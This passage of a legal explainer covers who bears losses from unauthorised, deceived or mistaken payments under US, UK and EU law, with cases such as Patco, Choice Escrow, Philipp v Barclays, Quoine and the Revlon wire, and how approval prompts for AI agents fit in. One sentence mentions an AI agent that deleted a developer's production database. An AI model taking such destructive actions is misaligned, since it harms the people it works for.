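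Even if the bureau withdrew the FAQs, the victim who read out her code would keep her best argument, because the rule about access obtained through fraud comes from the official commentary to Regulation E and the FAQs are only a compliance aid. Without the FAQs, however, banks could more easily argue that giving someone a code during a phone call was furnishing access.

### Credit cards

Regulation Z, which implements the federal Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Unlike Regulation E, it does not raise the limit if the cardholder is slow to report. Issuers can agree to a lower limit, and some set it at zero, as America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics* notes.

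But the test of authority is broader for credit cards. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder's own behaviour can create apparent authority, so carelessness matters more than it does for a debit card.

In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a card to buy fuel for its jet, but only for the company's own flights. He also charged about $89,000 of fuel for flights chartered to other people. The Second Circuit held the company liable because, by handing over the card, it had given fuel sellers good reason to think he could use it, and they did not know about the limit.

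The same court went further in *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996). An office manager had fraudulently obtained a card on her employer's account and run up large bills. The court found that she initially had no apparent authority, because the employer had done nothing to suggest that she could have the card. But the employer received monthly statements listing her charges and did not examine them. The court held that this failure created apparent authority for charges she made after the employer had had a reasonable time to check the first statement.

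Cardholders can also dispute some charges even if whoever used the card had authority to do so. Regulation Z's list of billing errors includes charges for goods or services that the consumer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A shopper who willingly pays $900 for a grey sofa and receives a green one can dispute the charge. She must write to the issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge, and she can withhold the disputed amount while it investigates. If she chose green by mistake, the rule does not help her, because the shop delivered what she ordered. The rule also does not cover complaints about the quality of goods that she accepted.

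A separate rule lets cardholders raise some complaints about quality against the issuer, but only for the unpaid part of the bill. They must first try to settle with the seller, and the purchase must normally exceed $50 and take place in their home state or within 100 miles of home. Regulation Z protects businesses less, because its rules on billing errors cover only consumer credit. Its $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use does cover business cardholders, but an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for a company's employees can negotiate a different limit with the company.

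### Business payments and agreed security procedures

Under Article 4A, a bank must generally refund a payment its customer did not authorise. The exception applies when the bank and the customer have agreed on a security procedure, such as a password or a call back to a known number. If the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith, the order counts as the customer's own. A business may then have to pay for an order that nobody there gave. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) identifies these conditions as the questions courts have asked for years in disputes over unauthorised wires.

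A judge, not a jury, decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. Even if the procedure was reasonable, the customer can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not use the customer's staff, systems or information to get in. This is hard to prove when, as often happens, the thief got the password from an infected computer in the customer's office.

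If an authorised employee sends a payment, the order is the company's own, even if a forged invoice deceived the employee. The quality of the security procedure is then irrelevant.

### Patco: a bank that ignored its own alarms

Patco, a small construction company in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay wages on Fridays. In May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions made six withdrawals totaling $588,851 over seven days. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, so Patco lost $345,444.

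The bank's software gave each transaction a risk score. Patco's scores had generally ranged from 10 to 214, but the first fraudulent payment scored 790. The thieves used a computer that Patco had never used and sent money to people it had never paid. But nobody at the bank reviewed high-risk transactions or warned the customer about them. A high score only triggered the security questions, which the bank was already asking for every payment over $1.

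In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit reversed a lower court's ruling for the bank and held that the security procedure was not commercially reasonable. One of its main reasons was the $1 threshold, which made Patco's staff type their answers for practically every payment. Asking so often made the account less safe, because it gave any spyware on their computers many more chances to record the answers. The court did not order the bank to pay, though, and left open whether Patco had failed in duties of its own. The case later settled.

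### Choice Escrow: a customer that declined a safeguard

Choice Escrow handled money for property sales in Missouri. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered a safeguard called dual control, which required one employee to create a payment and a second to approve it from a separate login. Choice declined in writing, explaining that it often had only one person in the office.

Choice later asked the bank about a fraud in which thieves stole passwords and wired money abroad, and asked whether the bank could block foreign wires. The bank said it could not block only foreign wires and recommended dual control, which Choice again declined. In March 2010 thieves used an employee's stolen login to wire $440,000 to Cyprus.

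In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank and left its customer, Choice, to bear the loss. Under Article 4A, a procedure that the customer chose counts as commercially reasonable if the customer refused a reasonable one that the bank offered and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under the chosen procedure. According to the official comments, such a customer has "voluntarily assumed the risk of failure of the procedure". The court thought that dual control, which requires a second employee to approve each payment, would have suited Choice despite its small staff, because the second approval did not have to be immediate. The court also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

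This case is the closest payments precedent for someone who turns off an approval prompt because it is inconvenient. But it depends on facts that many software users could dispute in their own cases, especially those who never opened a settings menu. The bank had warned Choice of the specific danger, Choice had signed a refusal, and a statute set out what refusing would mean.

Banks now write similar refusals into their standard terms. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, customers accept that the bank's security procedure is commercially reasonable, and those who do not use its mobile app are "declining use of this additional security procedure". Since November 2026, the agreement has also treated instructions from a customer's AI agent as the customer's own. The first two clauses may have little legal effect, because Article 4A leaves commercial reasonableness to the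 judge, and a customer who never installed an app has not refused anything as clearly as Choice did.

### Which rules cover online wires?

The two systems differ most when a thief empties a consumer's account by wire. If a thief uses a stolen password to wire $40,000 from a woman's savings and she reports it the next day, she would lose at most $50 under Regulation E, but she could lose the whole $40,000 under Article 4A if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

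Courts traditionally applied Article 4A to consumers' wires because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers a bank makes for a consumer over an interbank wire service. The National Law Review cites such rulings from New York in 2009 and Florida in 2022. New York's attorney general challenged this view in *New York v. Citibank*, a lawsuit over the bank's response to online fraud.

The state argues that an online wire consists of two transfers. First, the bank debits the account on instructions from the customer or a thief. Then it sends the money to another bank. On this view, the exclusion covers only the second transfer. The CFPB supported the state in the trial court in *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*, arguing that the exclusion's words "by means of" a wire service describe only the transfer between banks. Citibank replies that a wire is a single transaction and that the exclusion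 covers all of it.

In January 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let the state's main claim proceed. He reasoned that Congress wanted to protect consumers from frauds that use technology they might not understand, and that banks were better placed to bear the risk (Claims Journal, *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams*, 2025). Three months later he let Citibank appeal before trial. He did not expect the bank to win but thought its arguments "merit serious consideration" (Perera, *Citi Gets NY AG's Suit Paused For 2nd Circ. Review*, 2025).

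Banks also object on practical grounds. Article 4A is meant to make wires fast and final, whereas Regulation E requires banks to investigate disputes by fixed deadlines and sometimes to credit the customer in the meantime. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) describes the industry's fear that applying both to one payment would cause delays and reversals. The law firm also notes that courts in California have rejected New York's approach. Article 4A generally does not apply to a funds transfer if the federal Act governs any part of it, so a win for New York could displace Article 4A even for the step between the banks.

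The Second Circuit heard the appeal on April 6, 2026, and the judges seemed responsive to Citibank's arguments, according to Perera (2026), in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. A win for the state would protect the woman whose password the thief stole. It would not help her if he had persuaded her to send the $40,000 herself, because she would then have authorised the payment under either set of rules.

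## Does a deceived customer's approval count as consent in Britain and the EU?

In Britain, a customer whom a fraudster tricks into sending money has still consented to the payment and so authorised it, but since October 2024 her bank has usually had to refund it. In the EU the answer varies by country, because some complaints bodies hold that a customer who did not realise she was making a payment never consented to it. Under a new EU regulation, now close to adoption, people who fall for a fraudster posing as their bank would get a refund, but most other victims would not.

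### The shared rule

The British and EU rules both come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015. Britain copied the directive's rules into the Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept them after leaving the EU. Under both, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank, such as entering a PIN or tapping a button in an app.

Consent is separate from authentication, the bank's check that the payer used the right card, code or device. Most online payments need strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of three things: something the customer has, something she knows and something she is, such as a fingerprint. But a thief with a stolen card and PIN can also pass authentication, so if a customer denies authorising a payment, a record of authentication does not necessarily prove that she authorised it.

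Such a record still counts as evidence. In a 2016 case about codes sent by text message, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a bank may rely on a presumption that its customer authorised the payment. The bank must first prove that its system was practically impossible to defeat at the time and that it worked properly on the day. The customer can then rebut the presumption with facts that make misuse a serious possibility.

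If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in Britain. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she failed to keep her card or codes safe on purpose or through gross negligence. Gross negligence requires a significant degree of carelessness, more than an ordinary slip.

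Banks have often refused any refund because they suspected gross negligence. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled against this in a Polish case, *Tukowiecka*, which its *Payment services* (2026) summarises. A woman selling something online followed a link from a supposed buyer to a copy of her bank's website and typed in her login details. The fraudster took about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court held that the bank must refund her first and can then try to recover the money, but it must prove gross negligence to do so. If the bank could withhold the refund, she would have to sue to get it. The ruling does not bind British courts, although the British rule has much the same wording.

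Customers do not always bear the full loss, even when their gross negligence is proven. According to *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (van Praag, Steennot, Kjørven and colleagues, 2025), Denmark, Sweden and Norway cap a customer's liability by statute unless she acted fraudulently or intentionally. Dutch courts can leave part of the loss with the bank.

None of these rules gives a refund for an authorised payment. A customer who sends her savings to a fraudster's account therefore has a strong reason to argue that she did not authorise the payment, even if she clearly tapped the button to approve it.

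### Philipp v Barclays: a real instruction for a false reason

*Philipp v Barclays*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in July 2023, is the leading British case on authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that the couple were helping the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Crime Agency with an investigation, and that their savings were in danger. She went to Barclays branches and asked the bank to send £700,000, in two payments, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before making each payment, and she confirmed that she wanted it to go ahead, but the couple lost all the money.

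She did not dispute that she had given the instructions, but argued that Barclays should have held back because the circumstances were suspicious. Her lawyers relied on the *Quincecare* duty, named after a 1988 decision, under which a bank must not carry out an instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe the instruction is an attempt to defraud its customer. The Court of Appeal had accepted that the duty could protect someone in her position.

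The Supreme Court disagreed. In the earlier cases, someone acting for the customer, typically a company director, had tried to steal the customer's money. A director has no real authority to steal from his own company, so a bank with good reason to suspect theft also has reason to doubt that the company has given the instruction. Mrs Philipp had undoubtedly given the instruction herself. The fraudsters had lied to her about why she should pay, but she did want Barclays to send the money. A bank must promptly carry out a clear instruction from the customer herself, and it is not the bank's job to judge whether the payment is wise.

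The result fits the usual European approach to contracts. Van Praag and colleagues point out that two influential statements of common European contract principles let a person get out of a contract because of a third party's fraud only if the other party to the contract knew, or should have known, of the relevant facts. A bank that processes millions of payments by computer rarely knows of those facts unless it has a duty to look for them.

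The judges treated whether victims should bear such losses as a question of social policy for regulators and Parliament. They also let Mrs Philipp continue with a narrower claim, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money after learning of the fraud.

### Britain's refund scheme

By then Parliament had already told the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment networks, to make banks refund victims. The scheme covers payments made on or after 7 October 2024. It gives victims a separate right to a refund without changing the law of authorisation in *Philipp*.

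The scheme protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities. It covers bank transfers within the UK over Faster Payments, and matching rules cover CHAPS, the system for high-value payments. It does not cover card payments or transfers abroad, so it would not have helped Mrs Philipp even if it had existed in 2018. The sending bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, although it can pause this deadline while it gathers information. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. The receiving bank reimburses the sending bank for half, which gives banks a reason to look for fraudsters among their own customers.

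Suppose the British householder from the earlier example had no AI agent and paid the forged £2,400 invoice himself. He meant to pay his builder and the money went to somebody else, so the payment falls within the scheme. His bank could withhold £100 and refund £2,300, then claim £1,150 of that from the fraudster's bank. Whether the scheme covers the payment is more open to argument if he used an agent. The regulator's definition, which van Praag and colleagues quote, requires someone to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and in that case the fraudster's lie reached the consumer through his software.

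A bank can refuse if the customer fell short of a "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence. The standard asks four things of customers:

- pay attention to a specific warning, from the bank or an authority such as the police, that this payment is probably a scam;
- report the fraud promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment;
- answer the bank's reasonable requests for information;
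- report the matter to the police, or let the bank do so.

The bank has to prove the failure. A general scam warning shown to everyone who makes a transfer is a weak basis for a refusal, because it does not tell the customer that anything is wrong with her payment. The bank also cannot apply the standard, or the £100 excess, to a customer whose vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself from the scam. This could include someone with dementia, or someone whose recent bereavement made her easier to manipulate.

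In the first three months, banks returned 86 per cent of the money that victims lost in scams covered by the scheme, according to the regulator. The scheme doesn't cover some payments, such as transfers abroad. Where it does apply, banks can bear most of the loss even when a customer's click counts as full authorisation.

### Three readings of "consent" on the continent

The directive doesn't define consent, and courts and complaints bodies have read it in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, a customer consents if she tells the bank to send a specific amount to a specific account. A second reading also requires her to understand that she is making a payment. The third, which is the most generous to the customer, requires that the payment go to the person she meant to pay, for the purpose she had in mind.

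Suppose a fraudster phones a woman and has her tap "approve" in her banking app. If she thinks she is cancelling a payment, she has consented only on the first reading. If she knows she is sending money but believes it is going to a safe account, she has consented on the first two readings but not on the third.

Norway, Sweden and Denmark have similar private law, but van Praag and colleagues found that they apply the term "authorised" differently. Norway's complaints body treats a payment as authorised only if the customer knowingly started a payment to a third party. It reasons that people who read out their security codes to a supposed bank employee should not be treated better than people whom the same caller persuades to move money to a "safe account". The complaints bodies in Sweden and Denmark look mainly at what the customer did. Sweden seems to make an exception for physical threats,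 and the Danish approach was being challenged in court in 2025.

In the Netherlands, a complaints body first found that a customer had authorised transactions because he had authenticated them himself. Its appeal panel found that he had not authorised them, because the fraudster had tricked him and he had not intended to transfer any money.

The Norwegian and Dutch appeal decisions avoid making a victim's rights depend on who pressed the last button, which can seem arbitrary. But they also make the bank's position depend on something it cannot see, because two customers can tap the same button beneath the same words when only one of them has authorised the payment.

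Where the payment does count as authorised, the customer may try to sue the bank for failing to protect her. National courts disagree about whether the directive permits this:

- In Belgium, most legal writers think it does not. A commercial court in Brussels agreed in August 2024, relying on rulings by the EU's top court that national law may not add a competing system of liability. Another chamber of the same court had applied the general duty of care the year before, and its decision went to appeal.
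- Dutch courts allow such claims, but customers rarely win. They usually have to show that the bank actually knew something was wrong. The few successful ones had reported the fraud themselves, and the bank had then been slow to act.

### Approving a payment in an app

Many disputes concern a customer who approves something in a banking app while a fraudster is on the phone. Courts often treat the payment as unauthorised, or assume that it was, and then decide the case on whether the customer was grossly negligent, so similar approvals can lead to opposite results.

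France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, ruled on such a case on 23 October 2024. A BNP Paribas customer received a call that his phone showed as coming from his adviser. The caller said someone had hacked his account and asked him to re-register some payees he already knew. He approved the operation in his app, believing he was securing the account, and lost €54,500. The bank argued he had been grossly negligent.

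The court upheld a ruling that the bank must refund him. It accepted that seeing a familiar number had made him trust the caller and be less vigilant. It also accepted that someone reading a fraudulent e-mail has more time to notice what is wrong than someone listening to an apparent bank employee report an emergency.

A German court had been much less forgiving in December 2023. The customer, a lawyer and tax adviser, followed a link in a text message that appeared to come from his savings bank. A man then phoned him, and on the man's instructions he confirmed something in the bank's app, after which a payment of €49,999.99 left his account. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that it was grossly negligent to release an order at a caller's request without paying attention to what the app displayed, and the customer got nothing back.

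The customers differed in that the one in Frankfurt was a professional and had followed a suspicious link. But the courts' reasoning also differed. The French judges considered why a reasonable person might not have examined the approval closely, while the German judges considered what a close look would have shown. In a dispute over an AI agent's approval prompt, a vendor would prefer the German approach and a user the French one.

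### How the EU rewrote authorisation

The new Payment Services Regulation is meant to reduce these differences. Unlike a directive, it will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents the governments, adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date for the final vote.

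So it is not yet law, and the EU has not published it in its Official Journal. It will enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months after that, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). Rules on checking the payee's name, and on banks' liability for getting that check wrong, will apply 27 months after entry into force. If the EU publishes it in early 2027, banks will have to follow the main refund rules from late 2028.

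The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text the negotiators agreed. Article 49 keeps the basic rule that a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. It adds that a payment is not authorised if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the payer's consent, for instance by using security details obtained by fraud.

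A year earlier, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Note on fraud-related issues in the Payment Services Regulation* (2025) had recorded strong support among governments for replacing "initiated or modified" with "carried out". Some governments thought this would make the concept of authorisation clearer and more balanced, but the agreed text kept the original wording.

The choice could matter when a fraudster sets up a transfer and the customer approves it in her app. She can say that the fraudster initiated it, but it would be harder to say that he alone carried it out. Showing that he initiated it is not enough, because he must also have acted without her consent. The bank will say that her tap was consent, so the outcome still depends on which of the three readings applies.

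The annex to the 2025 note contains two broader protections that are not in the agreed text. One would have required consent to cover the amount and the payee. The other would have treated a payment as unauthorised if someone had manipulated the payer "through social engineering" into sending money to an unintended recipient. Either would have given the victim of a forged invoice a good argument that he had never authorised the payment. Negotiators also planned to drop a draft explanation that began "Authorisation is based on an intention or a contribution in fact", because they found it too unclear.

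The question therefore remains partly open. Recital 79, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the Regulation, accepts that a customer may have authorised a payment "on manipulated premises affecting the integrity of the consent". It also says that courts should consider the conditions in which she consented when deciding whether she authorised the payment. A bank could cite the first statement, and a Norwegian or Dutch body could cite the second to support its present approach.

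Article 49 also lets a customer withdraw consent given in advance to a series of payments, after which any further payment in the series is unauthorised. Such consent resembles a standing approval for an AI agent that the user can cancel, though cancelling will not undo payments that the bank can no longer revoke.

### Refunds when the fraudster poses as the bank

Article 59 follows the British approach for one kind of fraud. If someone pretends to be the consumer's bank, using "communication channels attributed to" that bank, and so manipulates the consumer into making payments, the bank must refund the full amount. The article calls these payments "fraudulent authorised payment transactions", so it requires a refund without denying that the consumer authorised them.

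The channels include the bank's telephone number, e-mail address, website and app. A fake copy of the website or app also counts. The article may not cover a caller who says he is from the bank but rings from an unknown number. The customer must tell her bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank must pay or explain its refusal within 15 business days of receiving the police report. It can refuse if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent, but it has to prove this and must first invite her to explain what happened.

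The European Parliament wanted refunds for victims of people impersonating any relevant public or private body. Van Praag and colleagues were divided over which scams refunds should cover. Most favoured covering lies that exploit trust in the payment system, such as a call from a false police officer about the safety of someone's savings, but not romance scams or messages from a supposed relative. The governments and Parliament settled on the narrow version. Recital 79 cites the cost to banks and the risk that customers would become less careful as reasons for not refunding every fraudulent payment.

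For a consumer who is not grossly negligent and makes a domestic transfer, the results would usually be:

| What the fraudster does | Britain, since October 2024 | EU, current directive | EU, new Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls from the bank's number and has the victim send money | Refund up to £85,000 | Depends on how the country reads consent | Full refund |
| Poses as a relative in trouble | Refund up to £85,000 | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
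| Sends an invoice with his own account details | Refund up to £85,000 | Usually nothing, unless the bank mishandled the name check | The same |

The name check is the main protection against forged invoices in the EU. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account before sending a euro transfer. The Regulation will extend this to all credit transfers. If the bank does not check the name properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payment. If it correctly reports a mismatch and the customer continues anyway, she will normally bear the loss.

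Customers will also be able to set spending limits that the bank cannot change on its own. If someone raises a limit remotely, the increase will take effect only after a delay, which is four hours unless the customer has changed it. The delay is meant to protect even a customer who made the request herself, by giving her time to realise that a fraudster talked her into it.

Article 56 will let a bank withhold an immediate refund of an unauthorised payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence. The bank will then have 15 business days to investigate and either pay or explain its refusal. That would reverse the result in *Tukowiecka* for future cases.

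### When is a deceived customer grossly negligent?

Gross negligence will then matter more, since it can prevent a refund under either article. Recital 82 describes it as "conduct exhibiting a significant degree of carelessness", and gives the example of someone who keeps a card's codes next to the card, where a thief could easily find them.

For less obvious cases, the recital lists circumstances that courts and complaints bodies should consider. These include how new and complex the deception was, whether the customer had fallen for the same type before, whether she took adequate steps to keep her codes secret, and whether she had known characteristics that made her more vulnerable. If the fraud was new, they should also consider whether the bank had met its duties to alert customers to such schemes.

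Under the recital, it also matters whether the bank gave "clear, specific and bespoke warnings" and whether the customer ignored "specific, directed interventions". This resembles the British standard of caution. "Bespoke" suggests a warning tailored to the payment, such as one saying that the account is new and the name does not match. A general fraud warning shown before every transfer is clear enough, but it is neither specific nor bespoke.

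Governments also disagreed about this list. The 2025 note reports that most welcomed removing detailed examples of gross negligence, while some wanted to restore guidance about warnings and the customer's characteristics so that courts would apply the term more consistently. Under the compromise, courts are free to depart from the list. A separate recital encourages the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, to issue guidelines because countries interpret gross negligence so differently.

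The drafts included a factor close to the problem of approval prompts, namely whether the customer had checked the amount and payee displayed during authentication and, if not, why she had approved the payment without looking. The agreed recital omits this factor. A court may still consider it, since the list is not exhaustive, and the Frankfurt court's reasoning shows that failing to read the screen can weigh heavily against a customer. But a bank will not be able to cite any text in the Regulation that treats this failure as a sign of gross negligence.

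## Can an approval given by mistake be undone?

People also approve the wrong thing when nobody is trying to deceive them, because they misread a figure or misunderstand what a button does. They can sometimes cancel a contract made this way, and they can usually recover money sent by mistake from whoever received it. In both cases, the result depends more on what the other side knew or was owed than on how carefully the person approving checked.

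These rules matter for agents that make purchases or payments. They would not help the developer whose agent deleted the production database, because she has no purchase to cancel and nobody is holding her data.

### Mistakes in a contract

Suppose a woman asks her shopping agent for 2 boxes of printer paper at $45 each, and the agent puts 22 in the basket. The approval prompt shows 22 boxes for $990, and she approves it without noticing the mistake.

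Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can sometimes cancel a contract because of her own mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make the deal materially worse for her. She must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault in causing it.

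The shop had no reason to suspect a mistake, since some customers buy 22 boxes of paper, and a $900 overspend is probably not unconscionable. She would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. If the agent had ordered 2,200 boxes for $99,000, to be delivered to a one-bedroom flat, a court could well decide that the shop should have known it was a mistake.

She also has no right to cancel if she bore the risk of the mistake. Under Section 154, a person bears that risk if she knows she has only limited knowledge of the facts but treats it as sufficient. A shop could argue that this describes anyone who approves a checkout without reading it. She could reply that she was only careless, because she thought she knew what was in the basket. Carelessness alone does not usually prevent a person from cancelling.

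English courts are stricter and generally let a mistaken party out of a contract only if the other side knew, or must have realised, that she was mistaken about its terms. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece, which cut the price to about a third. The buyer could not enforce the contract because anyone in the trade would have spotted the error.

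### The right to correct a slip

Section 10 of UETA, the US model law on electronic contracts, gives individuals a simpler right to undo a mistake. Colorado's version is *Effect of change or error* (2002), in the Colorado Revised Statutes. The right applies when a person makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She does not have to prove that the other party knew about the error, and the other party's terms cannot remove the right.

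For example, she might type "22" into a shop's own ordering chatbot, which ships the boxes of paper at once. She can cancel if she tells the shop promptly after learning of the error that she made a mistake and did not intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the paper, and must not have used or benefited from it. The right is of little use for digital goods, because the official comments treat mere access to information as a benefit.

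A confirmation screen normally defeats this right. The comments give it as an example of a safeguard that businesses can build in so that the rule doesn't apply to them. If the chatbot had displayed "22 boxes, $990" and asked her to confirm, she would have had an opportunity to correct the mistake, even if she clicked without looking. She could still try to undo the order under the ordinary law of mistake, but she would have to meet the harder test in section 153.

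The confirmation screen probably has to show the error. The comments describe a screen "setting forth all the information the individual initially approved". A button labelled only "Confirm order?" doesn't show a buyer that she typed the wrong quantity. She could also argue that a prompt that summarises an order inaccurately gave her no way to discover the error.

Section 10 works less well when the agent is the user's own, as in the original example, where her shopping agent turned 2 into 22. First, the right covers only errors that an individual makes. Under the comments, a mistake by software is a system error, which is normally left to the general law of mistake. Second, the Colorado text and the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* both refer to the electronic agent "of another person". She could argue that the agent belongs to the vendor that runs it, but the contract she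 is trying to cancel is with the shop.

She would have a better case if she had typed "22" herself and her agent had passed it on to a shop whose checkout had no confirmation step. The error would then be hers, and she could argue that she was dealing with the shop's software and using her agent as a tool. But most checkouts have a confirmation page. If her agent clicked through it, the shop would say that it had offered her a chance to correct the error and her software had passed it up.

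Maine's wording is slightly different. The *Maine Revised Statutes* (1999) refer to the electronic agent "of a person", which could literally include the buyer's own agent. A court might hesitate to read it that way, because a shop can't control whether a customer's agent lets her check its work.

Another part of section 10 does cover mistakes by software. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the one who followed it can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too. A shop and a customer might agree that the shop will compare each order with a signed record of what the customer approved. If the record says 2 boxes and the shop ships 22 without checking, the customer can cancel even though her own agent caused the discrepancy. The rule would not help her if she had signed for 22.

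### When two programs make the contract

The law of mistake depends heavily on what the other side knew, and that test is hard to apply when the other side is a program. Singapore's highest court considered this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut its software off from outside price data, and the platform began automatically closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade. It matched their orders with offers from a trading program owned by another company, B2C2. When market data was scarce, that program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

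Nobody at either company knew about the trades as they happened. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and had no knowledge of their own. The judges therefore examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had set the fallback price neither knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it nor intending to exploit such a mistake. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have allowed Quoine to reverse them.

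The majority's approach fits AI agents poorly. Language models can respond differently to the same request, and their developers cannot foresee every deal, so a court may learn little from what a programmer knew months earlier. With an approval prompt, the court could instead examine what the person who approved the deal knew. If a seller's employee approves a sale at 250 times the usual price, the seller would struggle to claim that nobody there noticed anything odd, so the approval may help a buyer who agreed to that price by mistake.

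UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user cannot avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected.

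Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The second condition seems closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because it does not require actual knowledge.

A user who approved the specific action would struggle to meet the first condition, since she can hardly call an order unexpected if the prompt displayed it accurately. If the prompt was misleading, she could still meet that condition, but the shop may have had no way of knowing what her screen showed. She would be in a stronger position if she had given a standing approval and the agent had then done something bizarre.

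Article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a business could contract out of it, unlike the right to correct a mistake under UETA. Standard terms may therefore matter as much as the rule. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting a set for the European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), which the Institute has not yet approved.

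### Getting money back

A person who pays money by mistake can normally recover it from the recipient through a claim called restitution. If an agent misreads a plumber's $500 bill as $5,000 and the user approves the payment, the plumber must return $4,500. The user does not need to show that the plumber knew about the error, and her carelessness does not normally defeat the claim in America or England.

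Her agreement to the payment doesn't matter either. In *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the Second Circuit quoted an 1869 New York ruling about money that should have gone to the plaintiffs but went to the defendants with the plaintiffs' assent. The defendants could not keep the money because that assent "was based upon a mistake of fact".

The recipient has two main defences. One, change of position, lets him keep the money if he changed his circumstances so much in reliance on the payment that returning it would be unjust. A plumber who honestly treated the $4,500 as his and gave it to charity might qualify, but one who spent it on his usual rent would not.

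The other defence, discharge for value, protects a creditor when someone mistakenly pays him another person's debt. It applies only if he did not induce the payment by misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake. In *Banque Worms* (1991), a company told its bank to repay nearly $2 million that it owed to another bank, then changed its mind. Its bank sent the money anyway. New York's highest court let the creditor keep it because the debt was due and recipients of wire transfers need to be able to treat them as final.

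### Three approvals and $894 million

Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. In August 2020 Revlon wanted to pay its lenders some interest early. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's payment software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then divert the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank so that only the interest went out.

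By default, Flexcube sent everything out. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each. Citibank also required three people to approve the transaction. A contractor entered it and ticked only PRINCIPAL. A second contractor, who managed a team in India, checked it and saw nothing wrong. A senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three thought that ticking PRINCIPAL alone would keep the principal in the bank.

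When the second contractor released the payment, a warning appeared: "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" It did not state the amount or distinguish interest from principal. He intended to send the interest, so he clicked "YES". Citibank sent $7.8 million in interest and, by mistake, $894 million of its own money.

Staff discovered the error the next morning and at first blamed the software. That afternoon Citibank began asking for the money back. Lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million. Revlon's finances were so poor that the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and Citibank had just repaid the managers' clients in full.

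In 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money under the discharge-for-value defence. Revlon owed it to them, they had done nothing to cause the payment, and the amounts matched their loans to the penny. He thought they could reasonably believe that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had not accidentally sent nearly $1 billion.

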